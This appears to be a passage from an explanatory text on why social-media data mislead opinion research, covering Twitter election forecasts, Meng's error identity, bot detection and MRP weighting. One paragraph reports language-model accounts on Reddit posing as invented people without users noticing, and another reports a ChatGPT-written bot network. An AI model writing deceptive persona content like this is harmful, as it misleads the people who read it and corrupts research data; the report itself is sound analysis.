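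Coverage bias also differs between platforms. Carnegie Mellon University's *Using Social Media For Large Behavioral Studies Is Fast and Cheap* reports that Instagram appealed especially to young adults, African-Americans, Latinos, women and city dwellers, while women aged 25 to 34 from well-off households dominated Pinterest. Ruths and Pfeffer, the researchers it quotes, said that people who study social media rarely acknowledge such biases, let alone correct them.

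Gayo-Avello first asked whether his sample had too many city dwellers. In five of the seven states, denser counties had more Twitter users per resident, and in all seven, denser counties voted more Democratic. So having too many city dwellers in the sample probably explains some of the bias. But the link between density and Twitter use was strongest in California, where the forecast was nearly exact, and absent in Texas and Missouri, where the errors were largest.

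Age was easier to correct. Gayo-Avello searched online public records for his users' names and locations and found the ages of about 2,500 of them. People under 45 made up 78% of this group but only 47% of voters. He weighted the users so that each age group counted in proportion to its turnout, which cut the MAE from 13.1 to 11.6 points. Turnout figures from 2004, which a forecaster would have had before the election, worked as well as those from 2008. The correction helped most in Indiana and made the North Carolina forecast worse. The small overall gain is uncertain because he did not report an unweighted forecast for the same 2,500 people.

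Gayo-Avello took this as a sign that analysts can correct for age if they know it. It also suggests that age explained little, since weighting by age doesn't correct any bias within each age group. Pollsters who also weighted by party and past vote did much better, as a later section describes. At the word list's error rates, even a perfectly representative sample of Texans would have shown about 57% for Obama, so no set of weights could have corrected the Texas forecast.

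The remaining explanation was that McCain's supporters used Twitter less or kept their politics to themselves. Gayo-Avello thought it clear that they had tweeted much less, but he could not tell which of the two reasons applied. One of his lessons was "Silence speaks volumes", meaning that the people who don't respond can matter more than the data from those who do.

### Following changes instead of counting votes

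In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) used the same word list on a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 to test whether sentiment on Twitter rose and fell with the polls, and got much more encouraging results. For each day, they took the tweets containing a keyword, divided the number with a positive word by the number with a negative word, and averaged this ratio over 15 days.

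The ratio for tweets containing "jobs" correlated at 0.73 with Gallup's daily measure of confidence in the economy. For tweets containing "obama", the ratio also correlated at about 0.73 with Obama's approval rating as president in 2009, but its correlation with his support in the 2008 election polls was −0.08, effectively zero. O'Connor was optimistic about the sample, saying there was "no question that the Web is representative somehow of the population", according to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon* (2010).

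A correlation over time is a much easier test than predicting a vote share, because a measure that is always 20 points too high, or that shrinks every change to a tenth of its size, can still correlate perfectly with the truth. A word list too crude to estimate Obama's support in Texas might therefore still detect that the country was becoming gloomier, but only if its errors stayed the same over time. O'Connor and colleagues noted in a footnote that errors will not simply cancel if, for example, some demographic groups write in dialects that are harder for the software to analyze.

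Their successes are also weaker than the correlations suggest. Obama's approval fell fairly steadily through 2009, so anything else that declined that year would have correlated with it. Replacing "jobs" with "job" cut the correlation with Gallup's measure to 0.10, and "economy" gave 0.07. The researchers looked at some of the tweets and couldn't work out why. When they forecast economic confidence a month ahead, tweets gave a correlation of 0.775, compared with 0.804 for the latest available poll. Combining the two gave 0.810.

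The number of tweets tracked the election polls better than their sentiment did. Mentions of "obama" correlated with Obama's support in the polls at 0.79, but so did mentions of "mccain", at 0.74. O'Connor and colleagues suggested that both names appeared more often when there was election news, most of which was good for Obama that year. As in Germany, the number of mentions measured attention to the candidates rather than support for them.

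The relationship between "jobs" tweets and consumer confidence did not last either. Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues report in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* that it held through 2011 and then disappeared.

### An identity for the error

A sample of 4,358 people can give a worse answer than a handful chosen at random. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) derives an exact formula for this kind of error. He starts with a population of N people. Each person has an answer G, which is 1 for a vote for Obama and 0 for a vote for McCain, and an indicator R, which is 1 if the person is in the data and 0 if not. The fraction of the population in the data, f, is the average of R.

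The product R × G is 1 only for Obama voters who are in the data. The sample's estimate of Obama's share is therefore the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of G, gives the error:

error = [average(R × G) − average(R) × average(G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far being in the data goes together with voting for Obama. A covariance always equals the correlation between two variables, here written ρ, multiplied by both their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of G and dividing by f gives Meng's identity:

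error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

In a hypothetical village of ten voters, five support Obama and four post about the election. Three of the four who post support him, so his support is 75% among those who post but 50% in the village. The average of R × G is 0.3, and f times the true share is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Dividing the difference, 0.1, by f gives the error of 25 points. In the identity, ρ is 0.41, √((1 − f)/f) is 1.22 and σ is 0.5, and their product is also 25 points.

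The three terms stand for the quality of the data, its quantity and the difficulty of the problem. An analyst can't do much about σ, which is close to 0.5 in any close two-way contest. Collecting more data raises f and shrinks the middle term, but the term shrinks slowly unless f gets near 1. The remaining term is ρ, and random sampling works so well because it keeps ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N. When people select themselves, ρ depends on their behaviour, and there is no reason to expect it to shrink as the population grows.

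### What a sample of millions is worth

A biased sample can be described by the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. The mean squared error of a random sample of n people is close to σ²/n if the population is large. Squaring Meng's identity gives ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ² for the biased sample. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

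Suppose 1% of the roughly 231 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016 said how they would vote, and ρ was 0.005. The effective sample size would be 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 404, so the answers of 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as those of 400 people chosen at random. Anyone who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, but the bias would be 2.5 points.

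In an evenly divided electorate, a correlation of 0.005 means that 0.95% of one candidate's supporters respond and 1.05% of the other's. These rates differ by about a tenth, which is plausible for any group of volunteers. The correlation looks negligible because nearly everybody in both groups is missing from the data.

Meng got the 0.005 by comparing the official 2016 election results with a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study. Among respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, the correlation between taking part in the survey and supporting Donald Trump averaged about −0.005 across the states. For Hillary Clinton it was close to zero. The survey's 95% confidence intervals for Trump's share missed the result in nearly every state, and relative to the width of those intervals, the misses were generally larger in states with more voters. Meng calls this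 the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

Size does help when a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey that has a 60% response rate. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. Twitter's users in 2008 made up a far smaller share of the population than 80%.

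### Texas again

According to the official results in *TEXAS 34 Electoral Votes*, Texans cast 8,077,795 votes for president, about 8.01 million of them for Obama or McCain. Gayo-Avello's 4,358 Texan users are 0.054% of those 8.01 million, so √((1 − f)/f) is 42.9. Obama received 44.1% of the two-candidate vote, so σ is 0.496. The forecast was 20.3 points too high, so ρ is 0.203 / (42.9 × 0.496), or just under 0.01, which gives an effective sample size of about six.

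That correlation reflects classification errors as well as self-selection. Meng's identity assumes that the recorded answers are true, but here a poor classifier guessed them. Taken at face value, the figures mean that an Obama voter was 2.3 times as likely as a McCain voter to be in the data, but some of the "Obama voters" were McCain voters whom the word list misclassified. If the word list would have given Obama 57% in a representative sample, misclassification alone could have produced well over half of the 20-point error. The calculation also assumes that every user was a Texan who voted, which nobody checked.

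Gayo-Avello also could not have found ρ before the election. Everyone in a sample has an R of 1, so the sample contains no direct information about how R varies with the answer. Meng suggests estimating ρ from an earlier election and using it for the next, assuming that people's willingness to respond has not changed much.

### Vaccine surveys in 2021

In early 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Because the surveys asked a direct question, the answers were much less likely to be misread than tweets. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues used the CDC's count to calculate each survey's error and applied Meng's identity to it.

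The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By mid-May it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 points. The Census Bureau's survey had about 75,000 responses every two weeks and was 14 points too high. A survey by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses at a time, was off by 4 points. The CDC's own count may have been slightly wrong, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey was still at least 14 points too high.

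In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. A 17-point error from 250,000 people out of some 255 million adults implies a ρ of roughly 0.01. This is about the same as for the Texan tweets, even though Facebook had invited a random selection of its users and weighted the answers. These surveys are evidence that correlations of this size also occur in professional work with a clear question. They can't test the identity itself, which is true by algebra.

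Weighting again explained only part of the difference. The Facebook survey under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points and did not weight by education. But the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still far too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one of the Axios–Ipsos surveys using only age and gender, much as Facebook did. The reweighted survey overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access, which seems to have mattered more than the weights. Small surveys are not always accurate, though, and two of three others that the researchers checked also missed the CDC figure.

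The errors grew from a few points in January to their peak in May, so the large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. This counts against the hope behind *From Tweets to Polls* that a biased source can still track changes. Bradley and colleagues point out that ρ can change even if everyone's willingness to respond stays the same. Early in the year, vaccination depended mainly on who was eligible. Later it depended more on who wanted the vaccine, and those people may also have been more willing to answer surveys.

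The same surveys asked unvaccinated people whether they were willing to be vaccinated. At the end of March, the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness were on average 8.5 points lower than the Census Bureau's, although the questions were almost identical. There is no official count of willingness, so researchers could not calculate ρ or the error for either survey.

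## The 2010 US Senate races: fake accounts, heavy posters and a simple baseline

In *Limits of Electoral Predictions using Twitter*, Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011) took methods that other researchers had reported as successful and applied them to six close US Senate races from 2010. This was a harder test than the failed Texas forecast, which covered one election and used methods Gayo-Avello had adapted himself.

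### Six races, two methods

For the special election in Massachusetts on 19 January, the researchers collected almost every tweet naming either candidate over eight days, 234,697 in all. For five races decided on 2 November, they had a random sample of tweets from the last week of the campaign, 13,019 of which named a candidate.

They first counted mentions, as Tumasjan and colleagues had in Germany, but left out tweets that named both candidates. They then tried sentiment analysis with the word list that O'Connor and colleagues had used. Each positive word in a tweet added a point and each negative word took one away, and the total made the tweet positive, negative or neutral. For candidates A and B, the forecast was:

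share of A = [pos(A) + neg(B)] / [pos(A) + neg(A) + pos(B) + neg(B)]

Here pos(A) is the number of positive tweets about A, and neg(A) is the number of negative ones. Positive tweets about A and negative tweets about B both count as votes for A, and neutral tweets are not counted.

The table gives the Democrat's share of the vote for the two main candidates, with the two forecasts.

| Race (Democrat v. Republican) | Result | Mentions | Sentiment |
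|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (Coakley v. Brown) | 47.6% | 53.9% (wrong winner) | 46.5% |
| Colorado (Bennet v. Buck) | 50.9% | 26.3% (wrong winner) | 63.3% |
| Nevada (Reid v. Angle) | 53.1% | 51.2% | 48.4% (wrong winner) |
| California (Boxer v. Fiorina) | 54.1% | 57.9% | 47.8% (wrong winner) |
| Kentucky (Conway v. Paul) | 44.3% | 4.7% | 43.1% |
| Delaware (Coons v. O'Donnell) | 58.6% | 32.1% (wrong winner) | 38.8% (wrong winner) |
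| MAE | | 17.1 points | 7.6 points |

In Delaware, Chris Coons won 56.6% of all votes and Christine O'Donnell 40.0%, which gives Coons 58.6% of the two-candidate vote. Only 32.1% of the tweets mentioned him, so a forecast based on counting mentions was 26.5 points too low. Sentiment analysis was 19.8 points too low. In Kentucky, counting mentions predicted that Rand Paul would get 95% of the vote. Paul did win, but the forecast was off by nearly 40 points.

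Each method picked the winner in three of the six races. Six races are too few to show how often a method picks the winner, since a method that is right 75% of the time would still get three or fewer right about one time in six. The size of the errors is stronger evidence. Forecasting a tie in every race would have given an MAE of 4.1 points, lower than either method's. Gayo-Avello and colleagues put the usual MAE of professional polls at 2 to 3 points.

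The tie also helps to explain why sentiment analysis had the smaller error. If the software had labelled each tweet positive or negative by coin toss, about half of each candidate's tweets would have counted for each side, and the formula would have forecast something close to a tie however many tweets each candidate had. Random labels would therefore have produced a smaller error than the real classifier did.

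### Guessing the incumbent

Naming the right winner half the time is a poor result, because American congressional elections are easy to call. *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, a longer companion paper by Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello, reports that incumbents won 91.6% of the races they entered in 2008. In 2010, a bad year for incumbents, they still won about 85%. Always naming the incumbent requires no data about the campaign, so a method that is less accurate than that adds nothing.

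Incumbents stood in three of the six Senate races (Colorado, Nevada and California) and won all three, so predicting that the incumbent wins would have been right each time. Counting mentions picked two of these winners and sentiment analysis picked one. The incumbent rule doesn't apply to the other three races, where no incumbent stood, and it doesn't predict vote shares. Gayo-Avello's baseline, which repeats the previous result, does both, with a mean absolute error of 8.85 points over the six races. The error from counting mentions was much larger, and the error from sentiment analysis was slightly smaller.

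Several claims that had impressed the press look weaker when compared with the baseline of predicting that incumbents win. Facebook announced after the 2010 elections that its data could have predicted the winners of 74% of House races and 81% of Senate races. Both figures are below the incumbents' success rate. Metaxas and colleagues also cite a study in which Google searches correctly predicted 81% of one group of races in 2008 and 34% of the same group in 2010.

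Livne and colleagues did include incumbency, and adding candidates' tweets to their model produced only about two more correct predictions per hundred. Metaxas and colleagues point to another figure in the same paper, 49 correct predictions out of 63, or 77.7%. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the success rate of incumbents, which covers only the races they entered. Metaxas and colleagues also doubt that the gain from adding tweets would last, because candidates who learn which habits go with winning will change how they tweet.

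### Massachusetts, before and after the vote

The Massachusetts election filled the seat of Ted Kennedy, a Democrat who had died in office. Martha Coakley, the Democratic candidate, had led comfortably until a poll a week before the vote put her only two points ahead of Scott Brown, who went on to win. The researchers kept collecting data after election day, so they could see how the choice of dates affected the forecast.

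| Period | Brown's share of mentions | Brown's share by sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Six days before the vote | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Election day | 50.1% | 55.8% |
| Ten hours afterwards | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| Whole collection | 53.3% | 59.0% |

Brown won 52.4% of the two-candidate vote. His share of mentions over the whole collection was less than a point off, and could have been reported as another successful forecast. But the mentions from before the vote favoured Coakley. A third of Brown's mentions came in the ten hours after the election, when people were discussing his victory and what it meant for the health care bill in Congress. Metaxas and colleagues write that they twice "refrained from declaring victory", once over this match and once over the sentiment forecast, which was only about a point off before the vote.

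To check the sentiment forecast, the researchers labeled 2,259 tweets by hand. They used only tweets from users who gave a location in Massachusetts and had only one tweet in the collection, so that each tweet represented one person. The software's labels matched the human labels 36.9% of the time, averaged over five categories, compared with 33% expected from choosing at random among its three labels. Of the 592 tweets that opposed a candidate, the software marked 143 as negative and 194 as positive.

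The formula can also be applied to both the readers' labels and the software's labels for the same tweets. The readers found 515 tweets supporting Brown, 350 opposing him, 525 supporting Coakley and 242 opposing her. That gives Brown (515 + 242) / 1,632, or 46.4%. In those same tweets, the software found 340 positive and 121 negative ones about Brown, and 310 positive and 139 negative ones about Coakley. That gives him (340 + 139) / 910, or 52.6%, almost exactly his real share. (The calculation assumes that each tweet concerned only the candidate in its label, and leaves out 627 tweets that the readers judged neutral.) Using the readers' careful labels would have wrongly predicted a Coakley win, and the software's errors happened to move the estimate close to the actual result.

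As in Germany in 2013, interpreting the posts more accurately made the forecast less accurate. A forecast that comes close to the election result is therefore poor evidence that its method measured what people think.

Another check used the politicians whom people followed. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, scores members of Congress from 0 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The researchers gave each of about 14,000 users the average score of the members they followed, and compared it with the software's estimate of the user's preference between Brown and Coakley. The correlation was −0.18. The negative sign is expected, since people who follow liberals should like Brown less, but the correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation. It may be weak partly because following a politician is only a rough guide to a person's own views.

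### The smear against Martha Coakley

Metaxas and colleagues also warn that social media data differ from measurements of nature because people with something to gain can tamper with them. Their own data included an example. *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (Mustafaraj and Metaxas, 2017) describes how somebody created nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes on 15 January 2010, four days before the vote. The accounts sent 929 tweets to 573 users in 138 minutes. Every tweet linked to a website, registered the same day, that used a speech by Coakley out of context to claim that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms.

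New accounts have no followers, so nobody would normally have seen these tweets. The sender therefore replied to strangers who were already interested in the race, 96% of whom had tweeted about it in the preceding few hours. About a quarter of the recipients, 143 people, passed the message on to their own followers, and Mustafaraj and Metaxas estimate the resulting audience at 61,732. Twitter soon suspended the nine accounts, but the copies that real people had sent stayed up. According to Science News, it was impossible to say whether the attack affected the result.

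Metaxas and colleagues ran the word list on 925 of the attack tweets, and it marked 369 as positive, 212 as neutral and only 344 (37%) as negative. Under the vote-share formula, the smear against Coakley would have counted slightly in her favour. A count of mentions would have treated all 925 tweets as votes for her.

Removing 925 of Coakley's 52,116 mentions before the vote would have lowered her share only from 53.9% to 53.4%, so the fake accounts did not cause the wrong forecast in Massachusetts. The case is more worrying because the fake accounts took so little effort, and because deleting them would not have removed the retweets, which came from real people and may have reflected what they believed. Gayo-Avello reviewed the field and found that no researchers had tried to remove spam, propaganda or automated accounts before making their forecasts.

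### Heavy and occasional posters

Real people posted most of the tweets in Massachusetts, but some posted more than others. In *Vocal Minority versus Silent Majority*, Mustafaraj, Finn and colleagues sorted the 56,165 accounts in the collection by how often they had posted about the race. The table compares the accounts that posted most often with those that posted least often.

| | Posted once | Posted 50 times or more |
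|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 32,817 (58.4%) | 574 (1.0%) |
| Share of all tweets | 14.0% | 29.5% |
| Their tweets with a hashtag | 14.1% | 53.0% |
| Their tweets with a link | 29.7% | 49.4% |
| Their tweets that were retweets | 29.6% | 60.3% |
| Their tweets with plain text only | 42.0% | 8.0% |

Hashtags and retweets carry a message beyond the writer's own followers, so heavy posters seem to have been campaigning, while most occasional posters were commenting on the news. The occasional posters had been on Twitter longer on average, so inexperience doesn't explain the difference. They also took little notice of the heavy posters. Only 6% of their retweets came from that group, while most came from celebrities and news organisations.

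Some of the campaigning was organised. A conservative website, Patriot Action Network, offered its members lists containing 2,758 tweets to copy and paste, most of them aimed at journalists. One user sent 115 tweets urging people to join Brown's Facebook page. A social media analyst then predicted that Brown would win easily, based on his numbers of fans and followers, who could live anywhere in the country. This and similar "polls" were spread in 765 tweets. Supporters had inflated a measure of Brown's popularity and then cited it as evidence that he was popular. Brown did win, so a prediction based on a manipulated measure can still be correct.

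Heavy posters distort a count of posts only if they lean differently from everyone else who posts. Suppose 100 people post about a proposed law, 60 in favour and 40 against. Ninety-five of them post once, and the other five post 50 times each. If all five are against the law, there are 60 posts in favour and 285 against, so a count of posts puts opposition at 83%, when it is 40% among the people posting. If three of the five are in favour and two against, there are 207 posts in favour and 138 against, the same 60% to 40% split as among the people. Heavy posters in the Indiana study of House races may have leaned the same way as other users, which would explain why counting each user once hardly changed its results.

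Counting people instead of posts still does not correct for self-selection. The Massachusetts tweets that the researchers read by hand all came from people who had posted once, and those tweets favoured the losing candidate.

Mustafaraj and colleagues compared how people tweeted, but did not measure whether heavy posters held different opinions. Barberá and Rivero come closer to measuring this in *Political discussions on Twitter during elections are dominated by those with extreme views*. They estimated the sex, location and ideology of 12,000 people who tweeted about the main candidates in Spain's 2011 election, and of 50,000 who did so in the 2012 US election. Most were men, and city residents were overrepresented. In both countries the users divided almost evenly between left and right, but those furthest from the centre posted the most.

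The extra posts from the two ends can partly cancel in a forecast of votes, but posts from both ends lower the estimated share of people with moderate or mixed views. An analyst studying a population's values will often care about that share, so this bias may matter more for values than it did for votes.

A minority of users still writes most tweets. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site in the Elon Musk era* (2023) found that 20% of American adults on Twitter had written 98% of the group's tweets since Musk bought the company, according to Social Media Today. In a 2021 Pew sample, the typical user in the most active quarter posted 65 times a month, while the typical user among the rest did not post at all. Posting on TikTok is similarly concentrated. The most active 25% of adult users made 98% of the public videos, according to Pew figures in Marketing Brew's *A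 minority of TikTok users are responsible for most of the platform's content* (2024). The share of TikTok users who had ever posted did not vary significantly with sex, education or party, but this does not show whether the most active posters differ from other users in these ways.

The people who post also differ from one topic to the next. Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* (2023) describes work by Pokhriyal, Vosoughi and Valentino on this self-selection. Pokhriyal explains that even if everybody were on Twitter, people might take part only in topics that interest them or that they feel comfortable discussing in public. One set of weights for a platform's users therefore can't correct the sample for every question.

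The active users also change over time. Silicon UK's *Twitter's Top Users Posting Less, Pew Research Finds* reports that Democrats and Democratic leaners made up 61% of the most active tweeters in Pew's figures for the first months under Musk. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use* (2026) finds that posting on the site moved from leaning Democratic in 2020 to leaning Republican in 2024, mainly because Democrats became less active. Left-leaning users used to post 45% more often than right-leaning users and now post 5% less often, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform*.

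This is a problem for Meng's suggestion of measuring the bias at one election and subtracting it at the next. If the bias had changed direction with the posting, a correction from 2020 would have pushed a 2024 estimate further from the truth. The gap between posts and votes has not closed. In *X versus reality*, Benton, Luo and Choi (2025) compared the number of posts about candidates with the votes those candidates received and found a gap of nearly 40% in one case.

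### Bots at scale

Counting each account once limits the influence of heavy posters, but one person can still be counted many times by running many accounts. After Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011, an unknown attacker used 25,860 fake accounts to send 440,793 tweets and drown out political discussion under 20 hashtags, according to Lantern, a catalogue of research on censorship. The accounts averaged only about 17 tweets each, so they could have passed for moderately keen users, and a count of users would have included nearly 26,000 fake ones.

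*Social Bots Distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Online Discussion* (2016), by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara, gives the best-known estimate of bot activity in an American election. They collected about 20 million tweets from 2.8 million accounts in the five weeks to 21 October 2016. They identified bots with BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, a classifier that scores an account on features such as its posting times, followers and language. They estimated that about 400,000 of the accounts were bots and had written 3.8 million tweets, nearly a fifth of the total.

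Bessi and Ferrara ran the classifier only on the 50,000 most active accounts and extrapolated the results to the rest. If bots post more than people do, they are more common among the most active accounts, and the estimate of 400,000 bots is too high. The estimated share of tweets from bots is less sensitive to this because those 50,000 accounts wrote more than half of the tweets, but both estimates depend on the classifier.

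Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when bots are rare. If 200 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a classifier that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people will flag 180 bots and 980 people. An analyst who counts the flagged accounts will report that nearly 12% of accounts are bots, when the true share is 2%. About five out of six flagged accounts will belong to people, so deleting them all could do more harm than leaving the bots in, particularly if the classifier tends to mistake keen human posters for bots.

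Critics of Botometer think that something like this happened in practice. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested it on accounts they already knew to be bots or people. It mistook people for bots and bots for people, and its scores changed over time. For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots. They found none that fit the description of a social bot, and most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people. Botometer's developers have warned against treating any one score as the line between bots and people.

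The critics make the stronger case about published totals, and nobody should use those totals, including the 400,000, to correct an estimate. But fake accounts do exist, and the critics' argument doesn't show otherwise. Investigators identified the accounts in Massachusetts and Russia from other evidence, such as their creation dates and how they acted together, which is usually stronger evidence than a score for a single account.

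Language models have since made fake accounts harder to identify from their text. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. They identified the accounts from ChatGPT refusals posted by mistake, which a more careful operator would have removed. Software for detecting machine-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones.

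In April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting there through accounts run with language models. The accounts had left more than 1,700 comments over several months, some written as invented people with relevant personal experiences. According to the researchers' draft, no user had said they suspected that a machine wrote the comments. The experiment used few accounts, and researchers checked the comments before posting them, so it can't show how common such accounts are. But an analyst using that forum to study people's moral views in early 2025 would have collected invented life stories and opinions that nobody held.

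## Weighted estimates: the Xbox poll and later polls of social-media users

A sample of volunteers can still give a good estimate if the analyst knows enough about the volunteers, but the early Twitter forecasters mostly didn't. Gayo-Avello corrected only for age, which he had found for about an eighth of his users, and the correction barely helped. Pollsters who know more about their respondents have got accurate results from samples that look at least as lopsided as his.

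### How MRP works

The usual tool is multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). Suppose 10,000 people who play a video game answer a poll, 9,000 of them men and 1,000 women. If 40% of the men and 56% of the women support Candidate A, the raw estimate is 41.6%. If women are 53% of the electorate, weighting each group by its true share gives 0.47 × 40 + 0.53 × 56, or 48.5%. This weighting is the post-stratification step, and with only two large groups the analyst doesn't need the regression.

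Sex is seldom the only difference that matters, though, and the groups shrink quickly as the analyst adds traits. The 1,000 women might include 120 in California, 62% of whom support A, and four in Wyoming, one of whom does. Four women are too few to show that A has the support of 25% of women in Wyoming, so the multilevel regression estimates each group (or "cell") partly from its own answers and partly from those of similar people elsewhere.

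In a simplified version, the model predicts 56% support among women in any state and gives that prediction the same weight as 20 respondents. The estimate for Wyoming is then (4 × 25 + 20 × 56) / 24, or about 51%, and the estimate for California is (120 × 62 + 20 × 56) / 140, or about 61%. The adjustment is much larger for Wyoming because its cell has only 4 respondents, compared with 120 in California. A real model estimates the weight of 20 from how much the states differ, and handles many traits at once. The analyst then weights the cells as before.

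Weighting assumes that, within a cell, people who answered the poll think like people who didn't. Defining cells by more traits makes this assumption more plausible if those traits are related to both voting and answering. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of methods for online surveys, reports that the choice of variables matters more than the choice of model.

### The Xbox poll of 2012

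Wang, Rothschild and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015). They polled about 346,000 people through Microsoft's Xbox games console during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 were 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The unweighted answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney.

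The researchers had asked each player's sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Combinations of these traits define 176,256 cells, with an average of about two players each, so the estimates relied heavily on the regression. The corrected estimates were close to those of leading forecasters, who had averaged hundreds of ordinary polls. Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

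The Xbox poll had two advantages over tweets. Respondents said how they would vote, so nobody had to guess from the tone of their posts, and the poll also recorded their party and past vote. Young white men in Texas who call themselves Republicans and voted for McCain in 2008 nearly all vote the same way, so those who own an Xbox and answer polls can't differ much from the rest.

*The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014), a second paper on the same data, shows how much the Xbox estimates depend on adjusting for party. Weighting only by demographic traits, to match the 2008 exit polls, produced estimates that resembled telephone polls. Both showed Obama's support falling steeply after his first debate with Romney on 3 October. Adjusting for party as well removed most of the fall. Few people had changed their minds, but Democrats had become less willing to answer polls after Obama's poor performance.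 The telephone polls had therefore measured enthusiasm along with support, much as the German tweet counts had measured attention.

The method's users admit that it relies on judgement. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), whose authors worked on the Xbox survey, acknowledges that opt-in sampling "lacks a theoretical foundation" by the standards of random sampling and that its standard errors have no clear statistical meaning. The case for the Xbox poll therefore rests on the accuracy of its estimates.

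### Having a language model fill in the questionnaire

Twitter users have not answered a questionnaire, so an analyst applying MRP to them has to infer their traits from their posts. Cerina and Duch (2025) used a language model to do this in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, published in *Royal Society Open Science* in March 2026, and tested the result on the 2020 US presidential election.

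Cerina and Duch collected about 3 million tweets containing "Trump" or "Biden" from 492,539 users, searching around the centre of every congressional district for good geographic coverage. From these users they drew 4,459 who had tweeted at least ten times. They gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo each user's name, profile description and ten tweets, and had it choose the most likely sex, age group, ethnicity, income, education, 2016 vote and 2020 vote from fixed lists. They used a separate prompt for location. They shuffled the order of the questions because a model that has just labelled somebody highly educated may be more likely to label the same person a Democrat.

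They also paid 2,492 online workers to label the same kind of accounts by hand. The workers and the model gave the same 2020 vote for 81% of the 3,537 accounts with both labels (calculated from Cerina and Duch's table). Where both chose one of the two main candidates, they agreed 97% of the time. They rarely agreed on non-voters, and the model labelled only 71 of the 354 users whom the workers expected not to vote as non-voters. The other traits were harder to label consistently. Cerina and Duch estimate that, in a sample of 1,000, replacing a human reader with the model would put about 590 more people in households earning over $100,000. Nobody knows the true answers for these users, so the comparison can't show whether the workers or the model were wrong.

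Of the accounts that the model assigned to one of the two main candidates, it assigned 68% to Biden, who won 52% of the two-party vote. Cerina and Duch expected MRP alone to leave much of this bias, because supporting Biden seemed to make people more likely to be on Twitter and to post there, whatever their age or education. They therefore added a correction that political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng had developed for rare events.

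The correction compares how often each side's supporters get into the sample. In a simplified case, 1,000 users include 680 Biden supporters and 320 Trump supporters, while national polls put Biden at 52% and Trump at 48%. The sample therefore has 680/520 times the expected number of Biden supporters and 320/480 times the expected number of Trump supporters, so a Biden supporter is 1.96 times as likely as a Trump supporter to be in it. The model divides the odds of supporting Biden by 1.96 in every cell. A cell where 80% of users support him has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2.04 to 1, or 67%. Over the whole sample, 68% becomes 52%.

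The 52% came from the polls, so the tweets don't affect the national figure. In the actual study, the anchor was the average of the national estimates that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published during the campaign. The tweets contribute the differences between states and between kinds of voter. Cerina and Duch describe the method as a way to get local estimates where a national one already exists.

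The table gives the errors in the estimated margin between the two parties, averaged over the states. Root mean squared error (RMSE) resembles MAE but gives large errors more weight. Errors in a margin are roughly twice as large as errors in one party's share.

| Basis of the estimate | Average error in the margin | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 4,459 users, ten tweets each, labelled by the model | 5 points towards Biden | 6 points |
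| 30,154 users, five or more tweets each, labelled by the model | 9 points towards Biden | 10 points |
| 4,293 users labelled by paid workers | 9 points towards Biden | 11 points |
| Survey of the paid workers' own votes | none | 9 points |
| American National Election Studies, a high-quality academic survey | none | 3 points |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 4 points towards Biden | 5 points |
| 2016 results plus the actual national swing | 1 point towards Trump | 3 points |

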